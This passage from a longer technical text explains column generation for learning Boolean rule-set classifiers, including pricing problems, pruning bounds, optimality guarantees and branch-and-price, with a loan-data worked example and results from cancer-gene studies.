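As Lübbecke notes, the loop can use any rule with a negative reduced cost, not just the one with the lowest, whether an exact search or a quick heuristic finds it. *Rule Generation for Classification* (2021), which uses the same loop for weighted rules, describes returning some such rules as the pricing problem's only purpose. The exact minimum matters mainly at the end, to show that no rule with a negative reduced cost is left.

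Dash and colleagues therefore add every rule with a negative reduced cost that the solver finds during a search. Willemsen and colleagues tested the effect of adding several at once in their work on gene combinations, which aimed to maximise the number of tumour samples covered minus the number of normal samples wrongly covered. They ran the same method for up to five minutes, adding either one combination per round or up to twenty. For prostate cancer with combinations of seven genes, the best set scored 271 when adding one per round and 280 when adding up to twenty. With six or seven genes per combination, the gains were 2 points for breast cancer and 3 for prostate cancer. For breast cancer with at most three genes per combination, the runs took under ten seconds and the number added per round did not affect the score.

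On larger datasets, column generation usually reaches its time limit before it can prove optimality. When Dash and colleagues compared accuracy with simplicity, they allowed 45 seconds for each pricing problem and 300 seconds for the whole run. With a few hundred rules on a large dataset, the restricted master problem can have more than a million non-zero coefficients, and they found an interior-point method faster than simplex at that size.

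The final step restores the requirement that each rule is either in or out. The solver then chooses the best whole set from the generated rules, which are few enough for an ordinary integer program. Willemsen and colleagues report that Lawless and Günlük, in an early version of the method for fair classification, limited this program to 1,000 rules. In one experiment, Dash and colleagues ran the loop for several budgets, then solved the final program again for each one using the rules from all the runs. This takes little extra computation, and a rule generated under one budget may also be useful under another. The pool may still lack a rule that the best whole set needs, because the loop generated every rule to improve a fractional solution.

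### When the same rule keeps coming back

A careless implementation can get stuck because the pricing problem returns a rule that the restricted master problem already contains. Lawless and colleagues trace this *cycling* to the upper limit $w_k \le 1$, which the linear relaxation includes if one simply replaces "0 or 1" with "between 0 and 1".

This can happen with the loan data. Suppose the solver enforces the limit and "debt low" is the only rule so far, fully selected. If its five repayers each needed slightly more than one unit of coverage, the rule could not supply it, because it is already at its maximum, so each of the five would add separately to the loss. A weight of 1 for each of them is therefore a valid answer, and the solver may well return it. At these weights "debt low" has a reduced cost of $1 - 5 = -4$, the same as before it was added. The pricing problem returns it again,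 the weights stay the same, and "debt high AND income high", which would help, is never added.

The dual value of the limit itself is missing. It is 4 here and would bring the reduced cost of "debt low" back to zero. Solvers often handle limits on single variables separately from the other constraints, as the textbook explains, so someone who reads only the dual values of those constraints will overlook the limit's.

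The simplest remedy, which Willemsen and colleagues use, is to drop the limit $w_k \le 1$ and require only $w_k \ge 0$. They note that no variable will exceed 1 in an optimal solution anyway. Lowering a larger value to 1 keeps all the rule's positive cases covered, frees some of the budget, and never increases the loss. Without the limit, every rule in the restricted problem has a reduced cost of at least zero when the solver finishes, so the pricing problem cannot return any of these rules as an improvement.

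One can also keep the limit and prevent the pricing problem from returning existing rules. However, the search can still add a redundant condition to an existing rule, which gives a technically new rule with the same box and, whenever $\lambda$ is zero, the same reduced cost.

The simplex method can cycle in another sense, by moving through degenerate solutions with equal loss and returning to where it started. This happens inside the solver and is unrelated to repeated rules. Modern solvers have safeguards against it.

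### Mining first, or covering greedily

Column generation evaluates a rule by what it would add to the current selection, whereas methods that mine candidate rules first, such as Bayesian Rule Sets, evaluate each rule on its own before the optimisation starts. In the loan data, "debt high AND income high" ranked fourth at the start and first as soon as "debt low" was added.

Airlines went through the same change of method. *Column Generation for Linear and Integer Programming* (Nemhauser, 2012) reports that airlines in the 1960s assigned crews by generating possible sequences of flights up front, selecting some by rules of thumb, and giving those to an integer program. A later version, which many airlines used throughout the 1980s, repeatedly took a few flights, generated all the sequences for them, and optimised again. It often gave good schedules, but it could only find solutions that no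 small change would improve, and nobody could tell how far they were from the best.

Covering methods such as RIPPER also adjust to the rules they have already chosen, but more crudely. They delete the covered cases, which is equivalent to giving each one a weight of 0, whether positive or negative. After "debt low" is chosen, "income high" and "debt high AND income high" each cover three repayers and one defaulter in the remaining data, so a covering method that favors short rules takes "income high". The column generation loop still counts the defaulter who has low debt and high income, so it takes the longer rule. This is an improvement only under Hamming loss.

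Column generation can also drop a rule it selected earlier, which a simple covering method can't do. This advantage doesn't depend on the loss. Suppose there are six positive cases and only three rules. Rule A covers cases 1 to 4, rule B covers 1, 3 and 5, and rule C covers 2, 4 and 6. Each rule also covers one negative case that the others don't. Both methods select A first. The covering method then adds B and C to cover cases 5 and 6, and ends with all three rules and three errors. Column generation also generates all three rules, but it solves the whole selection problem again in every round. Once B and C are both available, it sets A's weight to zero, leaving two errors.

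Willemsen and colleagues ran all three approaches on data for breast and prostate cancer, in five tests that differed in the type of cancer or in how many genes a combination could contain. Two of the approaches started from the same list of 100,000 gene combinations. One added combinations greedily, and the other gave the list to an integer-programming solver. The third was column generation. They scored the results on unseen samples with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones:

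| Method | Mean score | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| greedy choice from the list | 0.667 | 28 |
| optimised choice from the list | 0.696 | 33 |
| column generation | 0.758 | 194 |

The order is as expected, but five tests on data for only two cancers are weak evidence. The greedy method beat column generation in two of the five. Much of the difference in the means comes from one test, on prostate cancer with seven genes per combination, where the scores were 0.390, 0.564 and 0.692.

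### Where the technique comes from

The classic example of column generation is cutting material to length. In *A Linear Programming Approach to the Cutting-Stock Problem*, Gilmore and Gomory (1961) sought the lowest-cost way to fill orders for pieces of various lengths from longer stock. Their program has one variable for each way of cutting a stock length, and there are far too many ways to list. In their worked example, a customer orders 20 pieces of length 2, 10 of length 3 and 20 of length 4. They begin with one simple cutting pattern for each length ordered, at a total cost of 240. The dual value of a piece of length 3 is then 6. A stock length of 9 costs 10 and yields three such pieces, worth 18, so that pattern has a reduced cost of −8. Adding it lowers the total cost to about 213.

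Gilmore and Gomory's pricing problem is a *knapsack problem*, which means finding the combination of pieces with the highest total value that fits into one stock length. They try a quick heuristic first and use an exact method only when the heuristic finds no improving pattern. Dash and colleagues reverse the order, running the integer-programming solver first and a heuristic if the solver runs out of time.

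Gilmore and Gomory said that the idea was implicit in two earlier papers. Nemhauser credits Ford and Fulkerson with proposing it in 1958 for network flows, when they had solved only a few small cases by hand. Dantzig and Wolfe turned it into a general method for linear programs in 1960, and Gilmore and Gomory appear to have been the first to apply it to a problem with integer variables. However, Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, describe an earlier, complete column generation algorithm for cutting problems, in a Russian book published ten years before Gilmore and Gomory's paper that remained largely unknown in the West. The earliest use of the term "column generation" that Nemhauser could find is in a 1969 paper on ship scheduling.

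## Finding the next box

When the data has hundreds of columns, computing every reduced cost, as was done for the loan data, is infeasible, and the pricing problem becomes a difficult optimisation problem itself. Dash and colleagues treat the missing rule as the unknown and use an integer-programming solver to build it from individual conditions.

### Building a rule from conditions

Let $z_j$ be 1 if the new rule contains condition $j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 if case $i$ satisfies the rule, and let $S_i$ be the set of conditions that case $i$ fails. The dual values $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ come from the latest restricted master problem, so here they are fixed numbers. The pricing problem is

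$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & \lambda\Big(1 + \sum_j z_j\Big) - \sum_{i \in P} \mu_i \delta_i + \sum_{i \in N} \delta_i \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \delta_i + z_j \le 1 \qquad \text{for every } i \in P \text{ and } j \in S_i, \\
& \delta_i + \sum_{j \in S_i} z_j \ge 1, \quad \delta_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } i \in N, \\
& \sum_j z_j \le D, \qquad z_j = 0 \text{ or } 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is the reduced cost from the previous section. Covering a positive case lowers it, so the solver sets $\delta_i$ to 1 for these cases unless the first constraint forces it to 0, which happens when the case fails any condition in the rule. Covering a negative case raises the objective by 1, so the solver sets $\delta_i$ to 0 unless the second constraint forces it to 1, which happens when the case meets every condition in the rule.

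In the loan data, an applicant with low debt and high income fails "debt high" and "income low". If that applicant defaulted, the rule must include at least one of these conditions to avoid the penalty. If the applicant repaid, the rule loses the applicant's weight if it includes either condition.

$D$ caps the number of conditions in a rule. Setting it to $C-1$ adds no restriction beyond the overall budget, while a smaller value keeps each rule short.

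This program has one variable per condition and one per case. The FICO data, after cleaning, have 347 columns and 9,871 cases, so the solver deals with about 10,000 variables instead of $10^{40}$. The number of constraints is a bigger problem. Nearly every column comes with its negation, so a case fails about half of them, and each positive case needs roughly 170 constraints. Lawless and colleagues replaced these with a single one,

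$$D\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \in S_i} z_j \le D ,$$

and required $\delta_i$ to be a whole number. The program is much shorter, but its linear relaxation is weaker. With $D = 10$, a rule containing one condition that the case fails lowers the cap on $\delta_i$ only to 0.9, so the relaxed program still counts 90% of the case's weight.

### The box with the greatest surplus

Geometrically, each positive case is a point with weight $\mu_i$, between 0 and 1, and each negative case is a point with weight $-1$. The pricing problem is to find the box with the greatest total weight, after subtracting $\lambda$ for each unit of complexity.

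Take the loan data just after "debt low" has entered the restricted master problem. The five repayers in that box have a weight of 0.2 each, the other three have a weight of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0. The total weights in the four cells are:

```
                debt low     debt high
             +------------+------------+
income high  |    -0.6    |    +2.0    |
             +------------+------------+
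income low   |    +0.6    |    -4.0    |
             +------------+------------+
```

A rule with one condition covers a whole row or column. The best of these, "income high", has a surplus of 1.4, while the upper right cell alone has a surplus of 2.

This search is easy with a single numerical feature and no complexity penalty. Once the cases are sorted by value, Kadane's algorithm finds the contiguous run with the greatest sum in one pass. Two features are still manageable. *Maximum-Weight Planar Boxes in O(n2) Time* (2014) gives a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of points. But every further feature adds two sides to the box, and each side can be at any value in the data, so $n$ cases with $p$ features allow on the order of $n^{2p}$ boxes, or $n^{46}$ for 23 features.

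### Maximum boxes and maximum agreement

Researchers studied similar searches before anyone used them to build Boolean rule sets. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (Eckstein, Hammer and colleagues, 2002) studies the problem of finding the box that contains the most positive points and no negative ones. According to *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which uses this problem to define a group of patients for a medical study, the 2002 paper proves that the problem is NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of features. The 2002 paper also provides a branch-and-bound method, the same kind of split-and-discard search that integer-programming solvers use, which took modest computing time in practice.

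The maximum box cannot contain negative points, so it can differ greatly from the box that the pricing problem chooses. In the loan data, the maximum box is "debt low AND income low", which contains three repayers and no defaulters. The pricing problem starts with "debt low" instead, because the two extra repayers outweigh the one defaulter. A single mislabelled negative in the middle of a cluster would stop the maximum box from covering the whole cluster, but would add a penalty of only 1 in the pricing problem.

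Louveaux and Mathieu (2013), in *A combinatorial branch-and-bound algorithm for box search*, score a box by the number of successes it contains minus the number of failures, and describe the maximum box problem as the easier alternative. Pricing uses the same score in its first round, when every positive case has a weight of 1 and the complexity penalty $\lambda$ is 0. In later rounds the weights differ between cases, and $\lambda$ may be positive.

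*Rectangular maximum agreement* is the problem of finding the box whose total weight has the largest absolute value, where weights can be any positive or negative numbers. It comes from regression, where the model predicts a number and a rule can raise or lower the prediction, so a box full of overestimated cases is as useful as one full of underestimated cases. Eckstein, Goldberg and Kagawa (2017), in *Rule-Enhanced Penalized Regression by Column Generation using Rectangular Maximum Agreement*, solved this problem exactly in each round with a branch-and-bound search run on many processors. Eckstein, Kagawa and Goldberg (2019), in *REPR*, added a much faster greedy search based on Kadane's algorithm, which does not guarantee the best box but seemed to work well in their regressions. When all features are yes/no columns, the problem is called *maximum monomial agreement*. This special case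 is NP-hard, so the general problem is too.

Using the absolute value would be a mistake for a Boolean rule set. In the cells above, the box with the largest absolute total, 4, is in the lower right and contains four defaulters and no repayers. A regression could give that rule a negative coefficient, but a rule set can only use it to accept four people who defaulted. Rectangular maximum agreement also does not penalize conditions, so a box with ten conditions ranks the same as a two-condition box of the same weight.

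### Why the search is hard

Lawless and colleagues prove that pricing is NP-hard by showing that it can be used to solve *minimum vertex cover*, the problem of finding the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. The museum with three corridors was a small example, where the corners are the points, the corridors are the links, and the answer is two cameras.

This becomes a pricing problem with one condition for each corner, one negative case for each corridor and no positive cases. Each negative case fails only the two conditions for the corners at the ends of its corridor. A rule excludes a negative case only if it contains a condition that the case fails. A rule that excludes all three cases must therefore include a corner of every corridor, so its corners are a valid placement of cameras.

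The solver must prefer few conditions without leaving any negative case covered. Lawless and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $1/(\text{number of conditions} + 2)$, here $1/5$. A rule with all three conditions has complexity 4 and a penalty of $4/5$, which is less than the penalty of 1 for covering a single negative case. The best rule therefore excludes every negative case with as few conditions as possible. The total penalty is $3/5$ with two conditions and $1 + 2/5$ with one, which leaves one case covered. The same construction works for any network, so a method that solved every pricing problem quickly would also solve vertex cover quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

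In these examples every reduced cost is positive, and the loop only has to check whether any rule has a negative one. This check is no easier than finding the lowest reduced cost. Suppose we add one positive case that satisfies all the conditions, with a weight of 0.5. An improving rule must then exclude every negative case and have a complexity penalty below 0.5, which at $\lambda = 1/5$ allows only one condition. No such rule exists, because one camera is not enough. A weight of 0.7 allows two conditions, and an improving rule then exists. Deciding whether an improving rule exists is therefore equivalent to deciding whether a given number of cameras is enough.

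The difficulty comes from the negative cases. *Boxing Problem* (Niu, Dey and colleagues, 2026) solves a related problem in polynomial time, but there no point is penalised merely for being inside the box. Each point carries a reward of zero or more, and the goal is to select points that maximise their total reward minus the side lengths of the smallest box around them. If one selected point is fixed and the box grows outwards from it, the penalty in each direction depends only on the farthest selected point. Selecting a point therefore requires a certain amount of growth in each direction, and the trade-off between reward and growth can be solved as a minimum-cut problem, a standard network problem with fast algorithms. The method repeats this for every possible starting point. In pricing, a negative case adds a penalty of 1 only when the box extends over it along every feature at once, and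 a minimum cut of this kind cannot express a penalty that depends on all the directions together.

Pricing is also polynomial if the rule length has a fixed limit, because one can then try every rule. With $d$ columns and at most $L$ conditions, the number of rules grows roughly like $d^L$, which is polynomial in $d$ only if $L$ stays constant. *Rule Generation for Classification* proves that finding the best rule of a given length is NP-hard, but that result treats the length as part of the input, so it can grow with the data.

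A polynomial-time search can still be too slow to be practical. The 347 columns in the FICO data give about 7 million rules with up to three conditions, which a computer can check, but about 41 billion with up to five. The algorithm repeats the search in every round and has to go through thousands of cases to score each rule.

### Discarding rules without trying them

Fortunately, a search can reject many rules at once. Suppose it has reached rule $k$ and is considering adding more conditions. Each extra condition can only remove cases from the box, so any longer rule covers no positive case that $k$ doesn't cover already. At best it keeps all of their weight and removes every negative case. Its complexity is at least $c_k + 1$. The reduced cost of any extension $k'$ therefore satisfies

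$$r_{k'} \;\ge\; \lambda (c_k + 1) - \sum_{i \in P_k} \mu_i .$$

If the right-hand side is zero or more, the complexity penalty is already at least as large as the weight of the positive cases still covered, so no extension can help and the search can skip them all.

In the loan data with a budget of 4, $\lambda$ was 2/3 and the five repayers with low debt had a total weight of 7/3, or about 0.47 each. "Income low" covers three of them, with a combined weight of 1.4. Adding a second condition would raise the complexity to 3 and the penalty to 2. Since this exceeds 1.4, the search can reject every extension of "income low" without checking any defaulters.

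Lawless and colleagues apply the test before adding each condition, using the positive cases that would still be covered afterwards. A condition that fails the test for one rule also fails for every longer version of that rule, so the search passes the list of rejected conditions to those longer versions.

The bound is weak when $\lambda = 0$, because it then rejects a rule only if the positive cases the rule covers have no weight at all. A search for the lowest reduced cost can reject more rules by comparing the bound with the lowest reduced cost found so far. In the cells above, once the search has scored "income high" at −1.4, it can drop all extensions of "debt low", because the repayers that rule covers have a total weight of only 1. Willemsen and colleagues used this method to make exact pricing fast enough for their gene combinations. If the loop adds several rules per round, this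 pruning can miss useful ones, such as "debt low AND income low", which has a reduced cost of −0.6.

*Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) uses a similar bound in column generation for decision trees, where each column is a subtree instead of a rule. The search fixes the first split and assumes that the rest of the subtree will classify every case correctly without further penalties. If even such a subtree would not improve the current tree, the search drops that split. In an example with eight cases, the bound after the first split is −1.00. The finished subtree makes no errors but needs two more splits, so its actual value is −0.80.

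### Searches that finish in time

The integer-programming solver can finish its search on small datasets, which Dash and colleagues loosely define as having fewer than a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred columns. It then either returns the rule with the lowest reduced cost or proves that no rule can help.

On larger problems, the solver runs under a time limit. This matters little as long as it finds some improving rule in time. Later, when improving rules are rare, the solver can run out of time without finding one, which leaves it unclear whether none exists or the search was too short. The loop can continue with a quicker search, but if that also fails, it stops without proving that no improving rule exists.

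For a quicker search, Lawless and colleagues use a *beam search*, which extends only the most promising rules of each length. It scores the one-condition rules by reduced cost and keeps the best 50. It then tries adding each remaining condition to these and keeps the best 20 two-condition rules. It repeats this step for longer rules, keeping 6 with three conditions, 6 with four and 5 with five. For the FICO columns, it scores at most about 29,000 of the 41 billion rules. The scores are exact reduced costs on the full data, so every rule with a negative score is a genuine candidate.

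Beam search never reaches rules with six or more conditions, and it misses a good pair of conditions if neither is among the best 50 on its own. If "debt at most 1,000" scores well, neighbouring thresholds probably do too, and they can crowd conditions on other features out of the top 50. Lawless and colleagues limit such near-copies among the rules the search returns by restricting how many can share the same first condition or the same first two.

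On their largest datasets, the solver rarely found any improving rule before the time limit, so they shrink the problem by random sampling, to about 2,000 cases and 100,000 *non-zeros*, the total number of times variables appear in the constraints. One of these datasets, *gas*, has 13,910 cases and 2,690 columns. Each case fails about half the columns, so 2,000 cases with every column would give about 2.7 million non-zeros. Getting down to 100,000 means keeping only about one column in 27. The chance that the sample contains all three conditions of a particular three-condition rule is then about one in 20,000. This figure overstates the loss, because a neighbouring threshold will often do nearly as well. Even so, proving that the sample contains no improving rule establishes almost nothing about the full data.

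Sampling cases also distorts the reduced cost. Keeping one case in seven shrinks the total weight in a box to about a seventh but leaves the complexity penalty unchanged, so the sampled problem favours rules that are too short unless one reduces $\lambda$ in proportion. A rule that looks good in the sample may have a positive reduced cost on all the data, but checking this takes only one pass through the cases.

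Dash and colleagues sample uniformly, so their sample includes some positive cases with a dual value of zero, which do not affect the answer to the pricing problem. Sampling in proportion to the dual values would avoid this. *When Simpler Beats Learned* (2026) compares that idea with machine-learned pricing in graph colouring, where each column is a set of points that can share a colour. Whenever the quick method finds no improving column, an exact solver searches until it finds one. The loop ends only when the exact solver also finds none, so using a fast search in most rounds still allows a proof that no improving column remains, provided that the exact solver can finish.

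*Rule Generation for Classification* replaces the pricing problem with an ordinary decision tree. Standard tree-growing software accepts a weight for each case, so one can use the dual values as weights. Cases that the current rules handle badly then have more influence on the tree. The method adds a leaf's box to the restricted master problem if its reduced cost is negative. A tree limited to depth 3 or 5 takes very little time to grow and provides at most 8 or 32 candidate rules.

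For the loan data after the first round, with a weight of 1 for each defaulter, a two-level tree would split on income and then on debt. Its leaves are the four cells, two of which have a positive surplus, so one tree yields both "debt high AND income high" and "debt low AND income low". Its leaves do not include "income high", which is in the best set within a budget of 4, because the tree has split that box in two. One could also check the inner nodes, but every rule from the tree would still contain a condition on the root feature, and the splits are chosen to separate the classes, not to minimise the reduced cost of any single box. An improving rule may therefore exist even when the tree has no improving leaf.

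*Rule Generation for Classification* also compares tree-based pricing with exact pricing on two-class datasets, with a limit of 300 seconds. The tree version finished within seconds, while the exact version almost always reached the limit. On unseen cases, the tree version was on average about 1% better in accuracy and about 5% better in F1-score, a measure that balances missed positives against false alarms. The exact version often had time for only a few rounds and ran with settings tuned for the tree version, so these results don't show that trees find better rules. They do suggest that, under a short time limit, many rounds of rough pricing can work better than a few exact ones.

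## How far the optimality guarantee reaches

When an exact search of the pricing problem finds no rule with a negative reduced cost, the loop has solved the linear relaxation of the master problem. It is tempting to call the resulting rule set "optimal", but people use that word for claims of very different strength:

- The solver has solved the linear relaxation. No selection of rules within the budget, even a fractional one, has a lower Hamming loss than the relaxed solution.
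- The solver has solved the whole-number problem. No actual rule set within the budget has a lower Hamming loss than the one it returned.
- The solver has bounded the gap. The returned set may not be the best, but its loss is at most a known amount above the best.
- The classifier works well on new data.

Only the last claim concerns cases outside the training data, and no proof about the master problem can establish it.

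Sometimes solving the relaxation also solves the whole-number problem. With a budget of 6, the relaxed solution for the loan data consisted of whole rules, so no rule set within that budget has a lower Hamming loss. If the relaxed solution is fractional, its loss rounded up is still a lower bound, because Hamming loss is a whole number. Any rule set within the budget that reaches this bound is optimal.

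### A bound when the loop stops early

On larger datasets the loop often stops before it has solved the relaxation. The loss of the last restricted problem, $z$, is then not a lower bound, because a missing rule might reduce it. But if the solver knows the lowest reduced cost, $r_{\min}$, it can work out how much the missing rules could help at most. According to Lawless and colleagues, no rule set within the budget can have a Hamming loss below

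$$\Big\lceil\, z + \tfrac{C}{2}\,\min(r_{\min},\, 0) \,\Big\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

To see why, take any selection of rules that satisfies the constraints of the master problem. The dual value $\mu_i$ of each positive case lies between 0 and 1, so

$$\xi_i \;\ge\; \mu_i \xi_i \;\ge\; \mu_i\Big(1 - \sum_{k \in R_i} w_k\Big).$$

The selection also stays within the budget, so $\lambda(\sum_k c_k w_k - C)$ is zero or negative, and adding it to the loss cannot raise the total. Together these give

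$$\text{loss} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in P}\mu_i - C\lambda + \sum_k r_k w_k \;=\; z + \sum_k r_k w_k .$$

Every $r_k$ is at least $r_{\min}$, the lowest reduced cost. Every rule has a complexity of at least 2, so the selection contains at most $C/2$ rules. If $r_{\min}$ is negative, the last sum is therefore at least $(C/2)\,r_{\min}$.

Dash and colleagues gave the same formula without the comparison with zero. When every rule has a positive reduced cost, which can happen if the best selection is empty, their formula gives a value above the loss of a solution the solver already has.

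The bound is pessimistic because it allows for $C/2$ single-condition rules, each as good as the best missing rule. For the loan data with a budget of 4, the loss starts at 8 and the lowest reduced cost is −4, so the bound is $8 - 2 \times 4 = 0$. After "debt low" enters, the loss is 4 and the lowest reduced cost is −2, so the bound is still $4 - 2 \times 2 = 0$. After "debt high AND income high" enters, the relaxed loss is 2.67. If the five repayers with low debt share their weight equally, the lowest reduced cost is −0.6, and the bound rises to 1.47, or 2 when rounded up.

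Once the solver has produced a valid bound, we can use it to judge a rule set from any source, including RIPPER, as long as the set uses the same columns and stays within the budget. Vidal and Ferry see this as one benefit of treating learning as optimisation, at least on smaller problems, because we can compare a quick method's answer with a known optimum or bound.

Finding $r_{\min}$ is difficult. If a beam search finds a rule with a reduced cost of −3, the lowest value is −3 or less, so putting −3 into the formula could give a false bound. An integer-programming solver that runs out of time usually still has a lower limit on $r_{\min}$. Lawless and colleagues point out that this limit is safe to use but may give a weak bound. With a budget of 40, each unit of uncertainty about the reduced cost lowers the bound by 20 errors.

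The cancer-gene experiments of Willemsen and colleagues show that the value of an unfinished relaxation can be misleading as a bound. The experiments maximise a score, so a bound is an upper limit. For prostate cancer with seven genes per combination, one version of column generation stopped after five minutes with a best set scoring 265 and a relaxed value of 270.4. With a faster pricing method, the same procedure found a set scoring 280, so 270.4 was not a valid limit. The first set was at least 15 points below the best, rather than within 6 points as 270.4 would suggest.

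Rounding errors in the solver can also invalidate a proof. If the true relaxed loss is exactly 3 and the solver returns 3.0000001, rounding up gives 4, and the solver could wrongly reject a set with a loss of 3. *Entropic Column Generation and Lehmer Branch-and-Price for Bin Packing Problem* (2026), a paper on packing items into as few bins as possible, avoids this by scaling the dual values up, rounding them down to whole numbers and solving the pricing problem exactly on those. It then adds an allowance for the largest possible rounding error. A similar precaution would work for rule sets, because the derivation above needs only $0 \le \mu_i \le 1$ and $\lambda \ge 0$. Slightly inaccurate dual values that meet these conditions still give a valid bound if one computes $\sum_i \mu_i - C\lambda$ and the reduced costs from them exactly.

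### A solved relaxation with a missing rule

Column generation can miss the best rule set even when it runs to completion. With a budget of 4, the relaxed solution for the loan data gives "debt low" a weight of 1 and "debt high AND income high" a weight of 2/3. The three repayers with high debt are each one third uncovered, which adds 1 to the loss. The defaulter with low debt and high income adds 1, and the defaulter with high debt and high income adds 2/3, bringing the total loss to 2.67.

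As before, the price of complexity is 2/3 and the five repayers in the "debt low" box have a total weight of 7/3. They need not share it equally. Another valid solution gives these weights to each repayer:

```
                debt low     debt high
             +------------+------------+
income high  |    1/6     |     1      |
             +------------+------------+
income low   |    2/3     |  no repayer|
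             +------------+------------+
```

"Income high" covers two defaulters and has a complexity of 2, which together contribute $2 + 2 \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{10}{3}$ to its reduced cost. Subtracting the total weight of the repayers it covers, $2 \times \frac{1}{6} + 3 = \frac{10}{3}$, leaves a reduced cost of zero. No other rule has a negative reduced cost, so the loop stops and the relaxation is solved. The relaxation's optimal value is 2.67 and the loss must be a whole number, so no rule set within the budget can have a loss below 3.

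But the solver has generated only two rules. Their combined complexity of 5 exceeds the budget, so the best set it can choose is "debt low" alone, with a loss of 4. "Debt low OR income high" has a loss of 3 and fits the budget, but the solver never generated "income high". It can report that its loss is at most one unit above the minimum, but not whether a loss of 3 is achievable.

If the solver had split the weight equally, "income high" would have had a reduced cost of −0.6 and entered the pool. The final selection would then have found the set with a loss of 3, and the bound would have proved it optimal. Both runs solve the same relaxation correctly and differ only in which of the equally valid dual values the solver chose.

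Choosing whole rules from the generated pool is known as *price-and-branch*. It proves only that the chosen solution is the best one available from that pool. *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing* (2026), a paper on routing network traffic, warns that people routinely confuse this guarantee with a stronger one.

### Branch-and-price

To close the gap, *branch-and-price* splits the problem into cases and generates new rules in each. In the loan data, the fractional rule is "debt high AND income high", so one branch requires it and the other forbids it.

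Requiring the rule uses three of the four units of budget. The relaxed solution can then add only half of "debt low", which gives a loss of 4. This is no better than the loss of the set the solver already has, so the solver drops the branch.

If the rule is forbidden, the restricted problem is left with "debt low", and the three repayers with high debt and high income have a weight of 1 again. The pricing search must skip the forbidden rule, or it would add it again. If the other weights are split equally, "income high" has the lowest reduced cost among the permitted rules, −1.4. Adding it gives the whole-number solution "debt low OR income high", with a loss of 3. The relaxation of the original problem already ruled out a loss below 3, so this solution is proven optimal and the search ends.

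The two branches are very uneven because requiring a rule commits most of a small budget, while forbidding one rule out of $10^{40}$ hardly changes the problem. In this example, forbidding the rule leaves the relaxed bound at 2.67, because one third of "debt low", two thirds of "income high" and two thirds of "debt low AND income low" fit the budget and give the same loss. On larger data, the search may have to forbid many near-identical rules before the bound rises, repeating the pricing loop each time. Dash and colleagues and Lawless and colleagues both describe branch-and-price as an option but consider it too slow for their purposes.

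### Boxes for treatment decisions

*Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2022) presents a branch-and-price method for deciding which patients should receive a treatment. The method learns from records of past patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes. Its model recommends treatment for every patient inside at least one of up to $M$ boxes. The method estimates from the records how much each patient's treatment decision matters, which turns the task into classification with a different weight for each patient.

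Each of their candidate boxes is the smallest box around some group of patients in the data, so the boxes do not depend on supplied thresholds. This restriction loses nothing on the training data, because shrinking any box to fit the patients inside it changes no recommendations. With $n$ patients there are at most $2^n$ such boxes. The pricing problem chooses an interval on each feature from the patients' values.

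The objective also differs from Hamming loss by counting each patient once, however many boxes cover that patient. Each new box therefore adds constraints that have no dual values yet, as with 0-1 loss. Tschernutter and colleagues calculate the new box's reduced cost from the dual values of the constraints on existing boxes. As printed, their formula seems to penalise a new box for covering a patient whom a selected box already covers, although this overlap doesn't make the objective any worse. The column generation loop could then stop before adding a useful box, which would weaken the optimality guarantee.

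When a relaxed solution is fractional, the method branches on the fractional box with the largest volume, because large boxes usually affect the objective most. It also solves the whole-number problem over the boxes found so far, which provides good solutions early and lets the search drop more branches. On data from an HIV trial with 1,056 patients and 12 features, no pricing problem reached its three-minute limit. In the experiments, however, the search could take at most 50 branching steps, and a run that reaches this cap ends without a proof of optimality.

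They also prove a *universal approximation theorem*. For any measurable treatment policy (in practice, any policy one could write down) and any desired closeness, with enough boxes and a large enough sample, some policy made of boxes is that close with high probability. Intuitively, finitely many boxes can fill almost any region apart from a thin margin, and a large sample has patients near the corners of those boxes. The theorem gives no way to calculate how many boxes are needed, and a policy with hundreds of them would no longer be readable.

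In simulations, their method had lower regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) than decision lists, trees and a linear score, and with larger $M$ it matched a neural network. The simulated problem suits boxes particularly well. Whether treatment helped depended on the sign of the product of four features, each between −1 and 1, so the region to treat consists of exactly eight boxes. The largest $M$ they tried was 10. Nine of ten medical practitioners rated the HIV policies as interpretable.

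### Exact search for gene combinations

In the cancer-gene study, Willemsen and colleagues allow at most seven genes per rule, which makes exact pricing feasible. Their depth-first search starts with one gene, adds others one at a time, and uses the pruning bound from the previous section to skip combinations that cannot beat the best one so far. It tries the most promising single genes first, because finding a good combination early lets it prune more. Without this ordering, the method did worse than a general integer-programming solver on the larger problems. Using the ordering and adding up to 20 combinations per round, each pricing search took 0.04 to 5.2 seconds on average, depending on the test, with more than 17,000 genes to choose from.

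A dedicated search also makes branching easier. It skips any combination on a list of forbidden ones, whereas a general solver would need an extra constraint for each. The algorithm branches on the most fractional combination and first tries the case that requires it.

With a limit of 300 seconds, they ran branch-and-price on 30% to 50% of the data:

| Cancer and genes per rule | Samples | Best set | Upper bound | Seconds | Branches |
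|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast, 2–3 | 496 | 455 | 455 | 7 | 27 |
| breast, 2–3 | 620 | 544 | 547 | 300 | 271 |
| breast, 6–7 | 372 | 273 | 273 | 260 | 397 |
| breast, 6–7 | 496 | 357 | 364 | 300 | 21 |
| prostate, 6–7 | 225 | 126 | 126 | 76 | 83 |
| prostate, 6–7 | 300 | 166 | 168 | 300 | 32 |

The search proved optimality in three of the six cases. All three needed branching, so solving the relaxation once would not have been enough. The time needed can rise steeply with the number of samples. For breast cancer with two or three genes per rule, the search took seven seconds with 496 samples but was unfinished after five minutes with 620. The remaining gaps are small, at most 7 points out of 364.

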